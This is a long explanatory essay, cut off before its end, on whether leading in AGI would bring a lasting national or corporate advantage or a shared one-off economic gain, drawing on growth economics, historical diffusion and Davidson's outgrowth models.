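# Would winning at advanced AI bring a lasting advantage or a one-off economic gain?

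## What does it mean to win at advanced AI, and what might the prize be?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the work people can. A handful of companies, mostly American and Chinese, are trying to build it, and governments have begun to describe the effort as a race that somebody will win. The United States government did so in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The Civitas Institute, a research centre in Texas, quotes the plan's aim to "set global AI standards and reap broad economic and military benefits". An article in Small Wars Journal (2026) claims that the winning country will be able to subvert its adversaries and shape the world order. Neither statement specifies how long the advantage would last, which is most of what people disagree about.

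The prize could be large but ordinary. A country or company would get useful AI first and earn a great deal from it until rivals bought, copied or stole what they needed (economists call this diffusion) and the lead shrank. Alternatively, the first to get there could end up with most of the world's wealth and power permanently. Their grandchildren would own planets, while everyone else would live on payments that the owners, or a government acceptable to them, chose to make.

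*Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), from the American policy research organisation RAND, sets out a more sober version of the two views. One is that rivals can invest and imitate, so early leads erode. The other is that AGI differs enough from earlier technologies that a leader could entrench itself for good. RAND uses "decisive economic advantage" for a lead that economic feedback keeps widening until the follower can no longer restore the balance. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's older term, "decisive strategic advantage", is stronger and means a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. RAND also criticises people on both sides for arguing mostly from intuition. That seems fair, and part of the trouble is that "lasting" can mean several different things.

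### Levels, growth rates and shares

A level effect is a one-time rise in output, after which growth continues at its old rate. A growth effect is a lasting rise in the growth rate. Relative share is one party's fraction of total output, wealth or power.

If an economy grows 2% a year, a level effect of 20% makes it 20% larger than it would otherwise have been, and the gap is still 20% a century later. If growth instead rises from 2% to 3%, the economy takes almost 19 years to gain the same 20%, but after a century it is more than two and a half times as large as it would have been.

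A one-off economic gain can give a country a lasting advantage. If only one country gets a level effect and keeps it, its growth returns to normal but its share of the world economy stays higher for good. If every country gets the same growth effect, growth is permanently faster and the world becomes enormously richer, but no country's share changes.

*Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, argues that AI could bring an ordinary gain while people are still a bottleneck and a growth effect once they are not. Extra machines lose value when there are too few people to use them, so adding machines cannot keep an economy growing by itself. Growth also needs better technology, which has sustained it at a roughly steady pace in the leading economies for centuries. Full automation, the state in which AI and robots can replace human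 labour in every task, including physical work, would remove the labour shortage. Machines could then build more machines, and each invention that made them multiply faster could raise the growth rate permanently. Trammell cautions in a footnote that the arrival of new kinds of goods might slow the acceleration or even block it, though he thinks a permanent block unlikely.

Shares of output need a separate calculation. In this example, two countries start with equal output, then one gets AI first and pulls 20% ahead. Here are their shares 20 years later, under three assumptions about how the lead changes.

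| What happens to the 20% lead | Leader's output compared with the follower's | Leader's share of their combined output |
|---|---|---|
| It halves every five years | about 1% larger | about 50% |
| It persists | 20% larger | about 55% |
| The ratio between them grows 10% a year | about 8 times as large | about 89% |

The rates are illustrations and describe no actual pair of countries. Still, the arithmetic has some consequences that are easy to miss.

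The size of the initial lead matters surprisingly little compared with whether the lead reinforces itself or fades. If the lead in the last row starts at 1% instead of 20%, the leader still ends up nearly seven times as large as the follower. If the lead in the first row starts at 100%, about 6% of it is left after 20 years.

The last row also asks for a lot. If the follower grows 2% a year, the leader has to grow about 12% a year, and has to do it for two decades without the follower catching on. Recent history runs the other way: Trammell and Patel note that for about 75 years the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. (They also think full automation would slow or end this catching up, so the record is weaker evidence about a world with AGI than it looks.)

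The follower in the last row grows at 2% a year, so its output rises by about half over the 20 years, even as its share of the total falls from 45% to 11%. Whether it has lost depends on what the output is for. The absolute amount matters for hospitals and houses, and the follower has more of both. But in a war, or in an auction for something nobody can make more of, its smaller share puts it in serious trouble.

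### Who could be the winner

The winner could be a state or bloc of states, a company, its shareholders, or the AI systems themselves. Writers switch between these, often within a paragraph, even though an argument that holds for one can fail for another.

A company can lose its lead without its country losing anything, for example if researchers leave one Californian laboratory for its neighbour and take their methods with them. A company can also keep its lead while most of the money goes to others. Trammell and Patel point out that most of the growth from railways went to the people who bought and sold the goods that trains carried, although the developers of a technology tend to get more of its product than the average firm.

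Shareholders are another group, and they need not live in the country that "wins". Trammell and Patel observed that at the end of 2025 an American could not invest directly in Elon Musk's AI company xAI through an ordinary retirement account, while the sultan of Oman could. Investors also do not automatically receive all of a company's profits. In the Astral Codex Ten post *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, the blogger Scott Alexander recalls that OpenAI's earlier structure capped investors' returns at 100 times their stake and assigned all profit beyond that to a non-profit arm. Under those rules, OpenAI could have ended up with most of the world's money without its shareholders owning most of it.

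Alexander thinks that whether a company or a state wins may depend a good deal on whom the AI obeys. Companies have strong reasons to train their systems to side with them in a conflict, and governments have equally strong reasons to demand the AI's loyalty for themselves. Companies write such priorities into documents that specify how a model should behave. If Alexander is right, the wording of those documents could affect who wins more than a year's technical lead would. He suggests that a polite letter from the White House could get the priorities changed now, while there would still be little resistance.

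Lasting wealth for owners of capital should be distinguished from a lasting lead for an AI company, because an argument for the first can count against the second. In *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, Rudolf Laine, writing as L Rudolf L (2024), observes that money today has trouble buying talent. The best people are few, rich backers often cannot recognise them, and many of them care more about their own projects than about pay. An AI researcher of equal skill has none of these drawbacks, because anyone with enough computing hardware can run a copy. Laine concludes that whoever holds significant capital when AI replaces labour will have a permanent advantage. But if an AI company's lead rests on unusually good researchers, the same change would, if anything, shorten that lead, because rivals with money could run as many equally good AI researchers as they liked.

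A country that wins at advanced AI could still limit inequality among its citizens by taxing its AI companies and paying everyone at home a generous income. But L Rudolf L worries that governments would find it hard to extend such payments to foreigners. The result could be extreme inequality between countries, resembling a worldwide caste system based on country of birth.

Finally, the AI systems themselves might win the prize. One reader replied to Trammell and Patel that capital will probably end up in the hands of AIs. The reader argued that fast technological change creates new kinds of capital and that AIs will know better than people which kinds are worth owning, so the human share could fall to roughly zero. This is only a comment under an essay, and it assumes that AIs could own property, or at least control it, on their own account. But L Rudolf L later added a note to his own essay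 saying that readers had focused too much on inequality among humans, and that his main concern was the position of humans as a whole once states and companies no longer needed them. If that went badly enough, it would hardly matter which country had been ahead.

### Is there a finish line?

In *AI Race*, Pradyumna Prasad and Nicholas Welch distinguish two kinds of race. A definite race has a clear finish line and an irreversible result, and it doesn't matter who led halfway. A marathon is one example. They suggest that settling the Moon is another, because a second arrival would find it far harder and more expensive to dislodge an existing colony. An indefinite race has no finish line. Competitors try to stay ahead at every moment, and either can reverse a loss. Prasad and Welch give the example of the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War, in which each side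 could answer the other's new battleships by building more of its own.

Prasad and Welch, writing for the newsletter ChinaTalk when GPT-4 was still the leading model, class AI as an indefinite race but conclude that falling behind for a year or two is not tolerable. If China briefly drew level and its leaders expected to fall behind again, they might decide to move against Taiwan before that happened. The historian Nick Mulder calls this now-or-never pressure "temporal claustrophobia".

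Both claims can be true, but only because a race without a finish line can still offer chances to do something irreversible. In the earlier example, a country's 20% lead halves every five years, so after two decades it is down to about 1%. But if the country used the early years to win a war, or to take something that nobody could later take back, its advantage would outlast its lead. Showing that leads in AI fade is therefore not enough to rule out a lasting advantage, which also depends on what a leader could do in the meantime.

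Knowing what to measure is also a problem. ChinaTalk's editor remarks that the powers in the naval race counted battleships, but submarines in the First World War and aircraft carriers in the Second turned out to matter more than almost anyone had expected. Similarly, a country could come first on every published test of AI models and later find that leading in factories or electricity supply mattered more.

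Some critics reject the racing language. The Civitas Institute accepts that being first has clear advantages but denies that AI is winner-take-all in the way the space race was. The Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* objects to treating innovation as zero-sum and argues that AI needs collaboration across countries and fields. The Civitas claim is a prediction about how the prize will be divided, so evidence could refute it. Stimson's objection is mostly advice on how governments should behave, and one could accept it while still fearing that a leader who ignored it would win permanently.

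### Where the planets and the dole come from

City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"* traces the word "underclass" to American debates of the 1980s. It cites the economist Isabel Sawhill, who in 1989 used the word for poor people who lived on the dole although they were able to work. In the AI version, the underclass would also live on the dole, but there would be no work for them.

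Much of the rest came from an essay that Rudolf Laine published as L Rudolf L on 28 December 2024. Even his best case is a society like "a more unequal, unprecedentedly static, and much richer Norway", where wealth comes from AI instead of oil and a person might matter because an uncle once worked at OpenAI. In a reply in early 2025, Alexander doubted this outcome and extended the discussion to space colonies. Laine then adapted a version of the essay for *The Intelligence Curse*, a longer series written with Luke Drago and published in April 2025 (Drago and Laine, 2025).

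The phrase "permanent underclass" caught on in San Francisco during 2025. According to an article in City Journal, it began as something of an inside joke, and people commonly used it to warn that you had a certain number of months left to escape, based on your own guess of when AI would automate almost all work. Pulsar's *Am I part of the Permanent Underclass now?* credits a New Yorker article by Kyle Chayka with spreading the phrase beyond the technology industry. On 29 December 2025, Trammell and Patel published an essay arguing that without strong redistribution, nearly everything would eventually belong to whoever was richest at the transition, or to their heirs. In a note recommending the essay, Patel described the descendants of today's most patient AI investors "controlling all the galaxies".

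In Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, Alexander mocks well-off engineers for worrying that they will never be oligarchs. He tells them that if a few oligarchs do take everything, their worst case is receiving a terraformed moon as charity from one of them. But Jasmine Sun, in a New York Times essay of 30 April 2026 (excerpted in New Savanna's *The coming AI-driven workplace apocalypse*, 2026), wrote that most people she knows in the AI industry think the median person is "screwed".

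In shorthand, the future these writers together describe is planets for the winners' grandchildren and a permanent dole for the rest, but they disagree on how bad the dole would be. City Journal reads the meme as a threat of irrevocable misery. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) considers people who enter the transition with little savings and cannot support themselves afterwards. L Rudolf L expects that governments could easily afford to keep everyone comfortable if AI is strong enough, but he worries that nobody could rise any more. The first two concerns are about absolute poverty and the third is about relative position, so a generous enough income would answer only the first two.

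Readers of L Rudolf L's essay argued about the planets as well. One said there was not much anybody could do with a whole planet that they could not do with half of one. Another replied that twice the resources might let someone live twice as long.

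## Why might AI bring only an ordinary economic gain that others share?

Most people who expect an ordinary gain accept that AI will become very capable, but they doubt that this capability will raise economic output as quickly as it raises test scores. They also expect customers to get most of the benefit, as they did from earlier inventions, and other countries to adopt the technology before the leader can gain a lasting advantage from it.

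### Why free computer work would only double output

Suppose an economy has two groups of tasks, such as work at a computer and everything else, and people spend half their money on each. If AI then makes the computer work ten times as plentiful, how much does total output rise?

That depends on how well one group can stand in for the other, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If it is 1 or more, piling up one kind of work can raise output without limit. Below 1, both kinds are essential and the scarcer one holds everything back. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, output is

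Y = 1 / (0.5/A + 0.5/B)

where A is the amount of computer work and B the amount of everything else. Both start at 1, so Y does too. AI then raises A while B stays where it is.

| Computer work (A) | Total output (Y) | Share of spending that goes to computer work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 9% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1% |
| unlimited | 2 | 0% |

Making half of the economy's work free and unlimited doubles output once. After that, growth has to come from the other half of the work. Most of the one-time gain arrives by the time computer work is ten times as plentiful.

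Economists call the tasks that hold output back "weak links". The idea comes partly from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made its rubber O-ring seals brittle. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) recounts that the accident helped to inspire the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" model.

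In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) give the general formula. If the tasks that become free account for a share s of spending, and the elasticity is σ, output multiplies by (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)). Setting both s and σ to one half gives the doubling above. Software is about 2% of American GDP, so free and unlimited software would add about 2% to output at an elasticity of 0.5, and less at the 0.3 they prefer. They assume a share of one third for all the work that people could do remotely on a computer, and making that work free would add 18%.

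These results are very sensitive to the elasticity. If it were 0.75 instead of 0.3, free cognitive work would more than triple output. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity between capital and labour, which is a related but different quantity. Nobody can yet measure what the elasticity used in these results would be in an economy full of AI.

Computers are the best evidence that weak links matter. A desktop computer has about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, yet American income per person has kept growing at roughly 2% a year, as it has for 150 years. Jones (2026) explains in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

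### The estimates, and how they have aged

The best-known low estimate comes from *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, a 2024 working paper by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI would affect by the average saving on each. He took about 20% of the economy's tasks as exposed to AI and assumed that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Experiments with writers and customer-support staff suggested savings of about 27% on labour, or about 14.4% of total costs. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a gain of 0.66% in total factor productivity (output from a given amount of labour and capital) over the whole decade.

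The estimate is dated because it describes the AI of 2023 and early 2024. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, and the experiments used chatbots that could not carry out long tasks on their own. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied in 2024 that different empirical choices gave about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times Acemoglu's estimate. Acemoglu kept his figure in the version published in the journal Economic Policy in 2025, and argued that even this could be too high because the early evidence came from tasks that are easy to learn. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* points out that his result is far from those of many other academic economists. Whatever the inputs, his calculation measures the gains from doing existing tasks more cheaply. It leaves out AI that invents things, which is the source of most of the very large forecasts.

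Jones and Tonetti do include invention, and start from history. They estimate that since 1950, machines in American private business have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If firms had stopped handing new tasks to machines in 1950, about 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Improving the machines on their old tasks would not have helped much, because the tasks still done by hand would have held back output.

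This history is less certain than it looks because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated in each year, a step they call heroic. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the minimum gap between machines and people drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti also label the paper preliminary.

They then run their model forward under two assumptions. If AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950, growth rises from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would have been at constant growth. (An earlier draft by Jones and Tonetti gave 19%.) If machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Unless some essential tasks always need people, incomes in the model then become infinite before 2060, a sign that the model no longer describes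 a real economy at that point.

In Jones and Tonetti's slow run, growth looks the same for the next 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or never manage the last 3%. Growth later explodes in the first case and sinks to the rate at which people improve in the second. People who cite the slow run for reassurance tend to leave this out, though 75 years is not very long for a question about grandchildren. Even if the model is right, nobody could tell from decades of unremarkable growth figures which future was coming.

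### What happens when people stop being the bottleneck

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI companies to weak links. But economists who stress weak links and people who expect explosive growth disagree largely about timing. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth takes off under full automation, much as Trammell and Patel expect.

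In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a reply to Jones, the blogger Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, while the fastest run in a later version of the model reaches 13%. He thinks robots will match a typical human at general labour around 2030, and he reads Jones's slow run as implying the 2040s or later. He suspects that this difference in timing accounts for nearly all of the disagreement. He thinks the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour.

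That last claim is mostly right but goes a little too far. A shortage of electricity would slow growth without capping it, because robots can build power stations. But they cannot build more land, and a fixed resource that nothing can replace would still limit output. Much less evidence also supports the forecast for robots than the forecast for office work. Bayesian Investor points out that the length of computer tasks AI can complete is growing rapidly, and claims that the pattern carries over to physical tasks. He may be right, but a trend in computer tasks is weak evidence about physical ones.

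Some people expect a permanent bottleneck. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes that this will be human verification. Even if AI does 99% of the work, it argues, the remaining 1% of essential oversight would prevent runaway growth. But a permanent bottleneck could still allow a one-time gain too large to call ordinary. If the unavoidable human part accounts for 1% of spending, Jones and Tonetti's formula gives about seven times today's output at an elasticity of 0.3, and a hundred times at 0.5.

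AI might also loosen the bottlenecks by speeding up invention. If no machine can wire a renovated house today, AI might design one that can. Jones and Tonetti's model already includes a feedback loop in which automation leads to new ideas and those ideas allow more automation. The loop is slow in their simulations because the tasks that still need people slow research along with everything else.

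AI research may have its own bottlenecks. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists computing power for experiments and training, data, and people, if AI agents lack the taste to choose good research questions. None of these has to be permanent, but a laboratory with a million AI researchers and too few chips would have many of them waiting to run experiments.

Other economists reach a different result from similar assumptions. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can run away even with bottlenecks, if automation spreads across tasks fast enough. A bottleneck therefore prevents runaway growth only if it lasts longer than the feedback takes to get around it.

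### Who would keep the money

Even a very large gain need not go to whoever produced it. *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, a 2004 paper by the economist William Nordhaus, tried to measure how much of the value of new technology ends up with the firms that introduce it. Because nobody records that share directly, Nordhaus worked out how much extra profit innovators would earn if they kept a given share of the savings from their inventions, and compared this with profits and productivity in American non-farm business from 1948 to 2001. Rising productivity should have brought large extra profits if innovators kept most of the savings, but not if competition passed the savings on to customers as lower prices.

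He concluded that innovators at first kept about 7% of the savings and that this share then shrank by about 20% a year, so after ten years they would keep less than 1%. Over the whole life of an innovation, they got about 2.2% of its value, and nearly all the rest went to consumers.

At that rate, a company that made every invention in the world would still keep only about 2% of the gains. If AI added $100 trillion a year to world output, the company would keep about $2 trillion a year. That would make it by far the most profitable company in history, but the other $98 trillion or so would go to others.

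Nordhaus's 2% is an average that includes many firms whose rivals copied them quickly. An AI company might keep less than 2% of the value it creates if competitors matched its models within months, because its best profits would last only that long. But the company could stop selling access to its best system and use it to compete with drug makers and chip designers instead of supplying them. It could then keep savings that would otherwise have gone to its customers, and start each new invention before rivals had caught up with the last. The 2% is a sensible starting point for firms that sell AI, but it is a poor guide to a firm that keeps its best system for itself, because Nordhaus's data end in 2001 and contain nothing quite like that.

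The bottleneck example gives another reason to expect modest profits. When computer work becomes ten times as plentiful, its price falls so much that its share of spending drops from 50% to 9%. Something like this happened to computers. In slides for a talk in May 2026, Jones shows that information technology stayed between roughly 3% and 4.5% of American value added over four decades, even as computers became widespread. He notes that scarce links earn the high returns, and computing kept getting less scarce.

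This argument assumes that sellers compete. A single company with the only good AI could restrict supply and keep the price high. Who gains also depends on who owns the scarce links. As long as those links are mostly human work, the money goes to workers, so many people share the gain. Under full automation, the money would go to the owners of land, energy and whatever else stayed scarce, though what would happen to wages is a much harder question. An AI company that expected this could use its early profits to buy those things.

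Part of the gain might never appear in anyone's accounts. Conversable Economist suggests that AI-based medical research could give the average person alive today several more decades of healthy life, and that this might matter more than any effect AI has on GDP. Drug companies would charge for the treatments at first, but other companies could copy them once the patents expired.

### Britain's lead and how it ended

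Britain is the closest historical example of a country that won at a transformative technology. It industrialised first, and for decades no other country was close. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that Britain produced about 3% of world output in 1700, 5% in 1820 and 9% in 1870. Its share then fell to about 8% in 1913, 6.5% in 1950 and a little over 3% by the end of the twentieth century.

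The rise was steeper in manufacturing. Paul Bairoch, another economic historian, put Britain's share of world manufacturing at about 2% in 1750 and 23% in 1880. By 1913 it was below 14%, because the United States and Germany had industrialised too.

Britain did try to keep the technology at home. Parliament banned skilled artisans from emigrating until 1824 and banned the export of much textile machinery until 1843. In 1789 Samuel Slater, a former apprentice at a Derbyshire cotton mill, sailed to America anyway with the designs memorized. He was soon building spinning machines in Rhode Island.

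The British grew richer even as Britain lost its lead. Their income per person rose nearly sixfold between 1870 and the end of the twentieth century, while their share of world output fell by more than half. Little of what Britain gained from the lead was permanent. It used its wealth and navy to hold an empire that covered about a quarter of the world's land at its largest, but most of that empire was independent by the late 1960s.

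Britain is only one case, though, and the American lead has lasted. The United States overtook Britain in total output in the late nineteenth century and has had the world's largest economy, at market exchange rates, for well over a century, although its share of world output has shrunk since 1945.

### How slowly do technologies spread?

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn followed 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They found that countries adopted a technology on average 45 years after its invention, and that newer technologies spread faster. In later work with Martí Mestieri, Comin found that poor countries had been catching up in how soon they got new technologies but falling further behind in how widely they used them, so a technology can reach every country without benefiting them all equally.

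Adoption is slow inside rich countries too. Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882. In 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove machinery in American factories, and their share took about two more decades to reach half. The economic historian Paul David, quoted in Rinehart's (2026) testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, called the electric factory "a long-delayed and far from automatic business". Factories gained very little from swapping a steam engine for one big electric motor, and owners had to redesign the building to get most of the benefit.

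In *The Rise and Fall of Technological Leadership*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) argues that a country's rise depends more on general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, than on dominating innovation in a few new, fast-growing industries, which is the usual explanation. He argues that these technologies raise productivity only after spreading through many industries over a long time. Wellisz (2024), in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, summarises Ding's view as the claim that broad adoption determines which nations rise. According to a review quoted by the publisher of Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, American firms pioneered fewer than a third of the relevant innovations in steel, electricity, chemicals and cars, the four industries usually credited with making the United States the leading economy.

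Ding's theory is good evidence against the idea that the first laboratory to build AGI wins for its country, but weaker evidence that everybody will share the gain. Countries differ widely in how well they adopt new technology, and the best adopters can stay ahead for a long time, as the United States did. If Ding is right, a lasting advantage is still possible, but it would come from things like having enough engineers in ordinary companies.

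The best-known argument that AI will spread in the same gradual way comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025 by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor. The paper separates inventing a method from building products with it and from people adopting those products. Narayanan's slides on the paper give language models as an example of an invention and an AI code editor as an example of a product. Individuals then start making simple apps, and eventually people and organisations adapt what they do. Each step takes its own time, so a jump in what models can do need not produce a jump in the economy. The paper counts electricity as a normal technology too, so a "normal" technology can still have large effects.

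Narayanan and Kapoor have held to this view since. In May 2025 they published "AGI is not a milestone", which denied that any threshold of capability would lead to sudden effects. In July they asked whether AI could even slow science, by adding more to the number of papers than to knowledge. That September, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* answered people who pointed to how quickly the public had taken up chatbots. It argued that anyone can get access to a tool instantly, but organisations still take a long time to work it into what they do.

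*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that gradual early effects do not show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies, because something quite unlike electricity could also start slowly. This seems correct, and it resembles Jones and Tonetti's slow run, in which very different futures look alike for decades.

AI could also spread faster than the dynamo did. People had to redesign factories around the dynamo, but a sufficiently capable AI could do much of the work needed to adopt it, from rewriting old software to planning new layouts. A company founded around AI would have no older operations to convert. Legal and political change would still take time, as would gaining people's trust, and AI might not shorten those delays much.

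Even if AI spread no more slowly than earlier technologies, a delay could set followers back far more than it used to. If everyone grows at 2% a year, a country five years behind the leader has an economy about 10% smaller than it would with no delay. At 30% a year, the same delay leaves it with about a quarter of the output it would otherwise have. Britain's rivals had decades to catch up partly because Britain never grew very fast.

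## Could one country or company outgrow the rest of the world?

If growth became fast enough, a follower a few years behind might have almost nothing relative to the leader, even if nobody had attacked it. Tom Davidson examines this possibility in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might handle advanced AI. He asks whether economic growth alone, without war, could take the leading country to more than 99% of world output, which is far more extreme than RAND's decisive economic advantage. Davidson calls his conclusions speculative, but he lays out the steps clearly enough for others to check.

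### Why a bigger economy might grow faster

Under full automation, a shortage of workers would no longer hold back growth. A country could spend its output on machine labour, which would produce more output to spend on more machine labour.

This loop makes growth fast, but it doesn't by itself raise the growth rate. Suppose a factory full of robots can build a copy of itself in a year. A country with one such factory and a country with a thousand will both double their number of factories in a year. The growth rate rises only if the bigger economy also improves its technology faster, for example because it can put more AI researchers to work on better robots. The country with a thousand factories might then need only ten months for its next doubling. Economists call growth superexponential when its percentage rate rises over time.

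Something similar may have happened before. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that the growth of world output has sped up greatly over the last 10,000 years, although income per person in the leading countries has grown at a steady rate for the last 150. His explanation is that for most of history more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. This loop broke when families in richer countries began having fewer children. AGI would restore it, because more output would support more machines, which would produce more ideas. The figures for early history are very rough, though, and the acceleration took millennia.

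To show what this would do to countries of different sizes, Davidson gives them all the same growth curve:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Here Y0 is a country's starting output, t is the time in years and k sets how strongly size raises growth. The growth rate equals k times the country's current output, so a country with twice the output grows at twice the rate. For two countries with starting outputs of 2 and 1, and k = 0.01, the curve gives the following.

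| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio | Leader's growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2% |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 | 4% |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 | 10% |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 | 100% |

The follower does rather well by ordinary standards. Its output and growth rate both nearly double in 49 years. It is on exactly the same path as the leader, 50 years behind.

The formula gives the leader infinite output in year 50, so it can only describe growth for a limited period. A real economy would run into limits on energy, land or how quickly a factory can work. Davidson thinks these limits are a long way off, and finds it plausible that AI labour and physical infrastructure could eventually double in weeks. But he accepts that a leader who reached the limits of technology would stop growing and the others would then catch up, unless the leader had already taken something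 they could not get back, such as most of the resources in space.

The argument works even if growth never approaches infinity. In one of Davidson's footnotes, the leading country starts 50% larger than its follower, which is a 14-year lead at today's growth rate of about 3% a year. If both countries stay on the same accelerating path until output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead equals seven doublings, and the leader is 128 times as large.

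Could output double that fast? In *The industrial explosion* (2025), Davidson and his colleague Rose Hadshar expect AI to start by directing human workers, which they think could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Robots would then take over the physical work and could copy themselves about once a year using current physical technology. By comparison, they note, the number of robots in the world last took six years to double.

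In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder, a researcher with a doctorate in physics, uses a different method. He calculates how fast the economy's physical capital could reproduce itself if labour were free, using government tables of what each industry buys from the others. He finds that it could double roughly every year, and discusses this result in *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, a July 2026 episode of Forethought's podcast. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's interview with him commented that such calculations show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is.

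Even a doubling every year would not let one country pull away unless its rivals doubled more slowly.

### Why the leader would need half the world

The example so far assumes that each country grows in isolation. But countries trade and learn from each other, which could completely remove the leader's growth advantage. If the two countries pooled everything, the growth of each would depend on their combined output. Both would start at 3% a year and accelerate together, and the leader's output would stay at twice the other's.

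Pooling also makes both richer. After 20 years the leader's output is 5, instead of the 3.3 it would have reached alone, and the follower's is 2.5 instead of 1.25. A leader that wants a larger share of world output has to give up a good deal of its own output, at least for a while.

Davidson applies this to the United States, which produces about a quarter of world output. If it refused to trade, the other three quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. He replies that the argument still works for a country or bloc with more than half of world output, which could stop trading and still outgrow everyone else. It might not need to stop, because it could use the threat to insist on terms that protected its lead.

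In his footnotes, Davidson uses Britain's industrial rise to model how the United States could go from a quarter of world output to more than half. He puts Britain's share at 1% in 1500 and 8% in 1900, an eightfold increase. The ratio of US output to the rest of the world's is now 1 to 3. Multiplying the US side by eight makes it 8 to 3, or about 72% of the total, which he rounds to 70% in the text. The same calculation for China, which has about a fifth of world output, gives two thirds.

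This calculation depends heavily on the dates. Britain began to industrialise in the eighteenth century, so a count from 1500 includes more than two centuries of growth from before industrialisation. On Angus Maddison's estimates, Britain's share roughly tripled between 1700 and 1870. The same rise would give the United States about 50%, just short of the majority it needs. Between 1820 and 1870, Britain's share grew about 1.8 times, which would give the United States only about 38%. Britain is also a single case, and nobody knows whether AI would raise its leader's share by more or less than steam did.

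A group of allies would need less growth than a single country to produce more than the rest of the world combined. Davidson counts the United States (about 25% of world output), the European Union (15%), Japan (4%), Britain (3%), Canada (2%) and Australia (1.5%), a total of 50.5%. The group would lose this thin majority if Australia left. The count also depends on market exchange rates. After adjusting for what money buys in each country, the same allies produce well under half of world output. The adjustment matters because the growth loop depends on factories, power stations and machines, and exchange rates don't change how many of those a country has.

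The country with the best AI may not be the best at building things. In a January 2026 Forethought podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian state could still dominate industry if it lost the race to AGI.

### Could the leader afford to cut everyone off?

No country makes everything it needs. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. If the United States stopped trading with Europe, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could replace those machines. Davidson supposes that a sudden break might cut everybody's output to a third. The leader would still have most of the world's output, though, and could then outgrow the others. It might also use the threat of a break to negotiate better terms, or withdraw from trade gradually so that its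 output never fell. He adds that when an economy doubles every week, a few weeks of slower growth are worth accepting for dominance.

A leading country could recover quickly from breaking with its suppliers only if it were already growing very fast. In Davidson's formula, a country that loses two thirds of its output needs a century to get it back if it was growing at 2% a year, but only two years if it was growing at 100%. A real country would recover faster because it would know what it was missing, but a leader that broke with its suppliers early would still take far longer to recover than one that waited.

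Davidson also assumes that the break would hurt everyone equally. If a leader with 55% of world output lost two thirds of it while the others lost half of theirs, its share would drop to about 45%, and the others would pull away instead.

Potential partners have another reason to hesitate. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresees this might prefer that no bloc form at all.

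Davidson thinks the objection could fail in several ways. People take risks, as everyone who joins a coup does. AI might help the members make promises they could not break. The members might also share an ideology, such as liberal democracy, that no smaller group could use to justify excluding the rest. And a single country has a government that can prevent part of it from breaking away. He finds the points about ideology and government most convincing.

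The last one works well for a country but does little for an alliance. On his own figures, the United States has almost exactly half of the allied bloc's output. Once the bloc had outgrown everyone else, the United States and any one of its partners could outgrow the remaining allies. Governments in Europe and Japan can foresee this, and they would probably want firm guarantees before joining.

### Could followers copy fast enough?

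The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that followers can copy the leader, since imitating is easier than inventing. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades partly by adopting technology that already existed. In AI, he points to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. He also thinks OpenAI made systems like its o1 model much easier to reproduce just by publishing a graph, when it announced o1, showing that the model did better when it used more computing power to answer. Rivals can train on the answers of any model they can pay to use, and anyone who gets hold of a robot can take it apart.

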